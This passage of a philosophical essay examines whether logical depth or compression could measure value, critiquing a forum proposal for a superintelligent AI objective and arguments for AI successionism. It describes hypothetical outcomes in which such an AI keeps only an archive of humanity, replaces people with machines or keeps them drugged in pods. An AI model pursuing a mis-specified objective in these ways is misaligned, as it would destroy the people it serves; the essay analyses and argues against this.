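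In his 2013 talk, Bennett considers whether depth could be a measure of good. This measure would explain why destroying the last copy of a book is much worse than destroying one copy of many. A nuclear weapon is also complex, but Bennett suggests judging it by its consequences. The bombing of Hiroshima destroyed private thoughts and relationships that nobody could reconstruct from the rubble or from survivors' memories.

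Bennett sees a difficulty in how little copies add, since the happiness of many people should not be like many copies of a good book, "scarcely more valuable than one copy". He answers that people's experiences hardly overlap. This may be true, but it makes each person's value depend on being different from the others. If there were a second Earth on which everyone had lived exactly the same life as their counterpart here, destroying one of the two planets would kill eight billion people but remove almost no depth. Bennett concludes that ethics based on mathematics is possible in theory but unlikely to appeal to many people.

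A proposal on the online forum LessWrong, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, uses depth to tie the future to humanity. It imagines an all-powerful AI that maximises:

g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h)

Here *u* is a description of the universe and *h* is a description of humanity at the time someone switches the AI on. D(u) is the depth of the universe, and D(u/h) is its depth for a computer that already has *h*. The score is high if knowing about humanity saves a lot of computing time in working out the state of the universe. A future that ignored everything people had done would score close to zero, so the proposal seems to rule out an AI that wipes out humanity and starts again.

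But an archive could preserve the same information. One way to compute the universe is to compute humanity first and continue from there, so D(u) is at most roughly D(h) + D(u/h). The score therefore can't be much higher than D(h), the depth of humanity, and a perfect record of humanity comes close to that limit. The table uses invented units of computing time.

| Future | Time from scratch | Time given *h* | Score |
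|---|---|---|---|
| People continue their history | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Everyone dies, but an archive of *h* survives | 1,000 | 1 | 999 |
| Machines replace people and keep the archive | 6,000 | 5,001 | 999 |
| Machines replace people and keep no trace of them | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

The proposal therefore gives the AI a strong reason to preserve information about humanity but almost no reason to keep humanity alive. Its supporters could add a requirement that human activity continue. The forum author says in the discussion of the proposal that *h* should include whatever matters about brains, and that the AI could then move those brains onto more efficient hardware. Those brains would at least keep running. But anyone who prefers the running brains to an archive with the same bits must think that something besides the information is valuable.

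Another reader predicted that the AI would scramble the description of humanity over and over and fill the universe with the result, which would be easy to calculate from *h* and hard to calculate without it. The author has a fair answer, because repeating a pattern adds no depth and a scrambled string that looks random is shallow. A different reader feared that people would end up drugged in pods while machines fed them carefully chosen information. The same reader pointed out that the proposal depends almost entirely on the definition of humanity, since anyone who could write *h* could simply tell the AI not to let humanity cease to exist. The author replied that listing everything that might be relevant is easier than defining what is essential about people, but the same list would also work for the simpler instruction.

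### Whether compression needs a conscious mind

An archive seems a poor substitute for humanity mainly because nobody in it experiences anything. The same worry applies to machines that compress extremely well, unless they are conscious.

Schmidhuber thinks consciousness is a by-product of compression. In his 2008 paper on compression progress, he points out that an agent is involved in everything it observes, so it can shorten its records by creating an internal symbol for itself. For example, a robot whose arm appears in every frame of its video can store a model of the arm once and record only how it moves. Schmidhuber suggests that one could call the agent self-aware or conscious whenever it is actively using this symbol.

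This is a plausible account of why a compressor would represent itself, but it doesn't explain why the compressor would feel anything. Parking software also represents the car it controls, and few people think the car is conscious. In the 2012 essay, Hutter says he believes, more broadly, that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, whether it runs on a brain or a computer. If he is right, a successionist would at least not have to worry that a brilliant civilisation of successors would have no experiences.

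It would still not follow that their compression made them valuable. Suppose two computers find the same law and save the same number of bits, but only one of them is conscious. Someone who thinks that only the conscious computer's discovery matters values consciousness, or a whole that includes both consciousness and compression, rather than compression in itself. A high rate of compression is then just a sign that consciousness may be present.

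Compression could also be a poor guide to how much a mind matters. A woman with advanced dementia may learn almost nothing new and so make hardly any compression progress, but her pain matters as much as it did before. And if consciousness appears at some modest level of intelligence, a machine that compresses twice as well need not be any more conscious. Hutter's remarks about killing AIs face a similar problem, because restoring a program from a backup does not undo what it suffered if it was conscious.

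A successionist could therefore stop appealing to compression and argue instead that machines will have more or better experiences than people. That argument would need evidence about what machines feel and a theory of how to compare their lives with ours, and measuring how well machines compress data would provide neither.

### One value among several

Someone who thinks only compression is valuable has no lasting reason to object to the end of humanity. If they value the total savings from compression, they will want humanity to end as soon as machines can use our resources better. If they value finding the best description, or progress in compression, they will stop caring about our survival once we have nothing left to contribute.

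Few people hold such a view about any single good. A person who values compression alongside happiness, friendship and freedom has a reason to build better compressors and to fund science, but not to remove anyone, since machines can compress data while people go on living. Removing people would add only the compression that machines could do with the resources people use, which are small on a cosmic scale. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that left the planet alone could still use nearly all of that light.

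This holds only if the value of compression has some limit. If every saved bit counts equally, however many have already been saved, even a billionth of the Sun's light could power enough computers to outweigh eight billion human lives. Compression would then outweigh the other values, even though it was meant to be only one of several. But someone who values several things need not count this way. They can think that a great painting is good in itself without wanting to demolish a town to make room for a million copies of it. On the best-description and progress counts, the million copies of the astronomer's rival added nothing.

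Uncertainty is a further reason not to replace humanity. Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that we understand consciousness, meaning and value so incompletely that replacing humanity could destroy things we don't yet understand, perhaps irreversibly. He adds that people could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and that a wiser humanity could still decide on a handover later. Even someone fairly confident that compression is all that matters should take this seriously, because waiting would lose only some years of compression if they are right, while replacing humanity might leave nobody able to correct the mistake if they are wrong.
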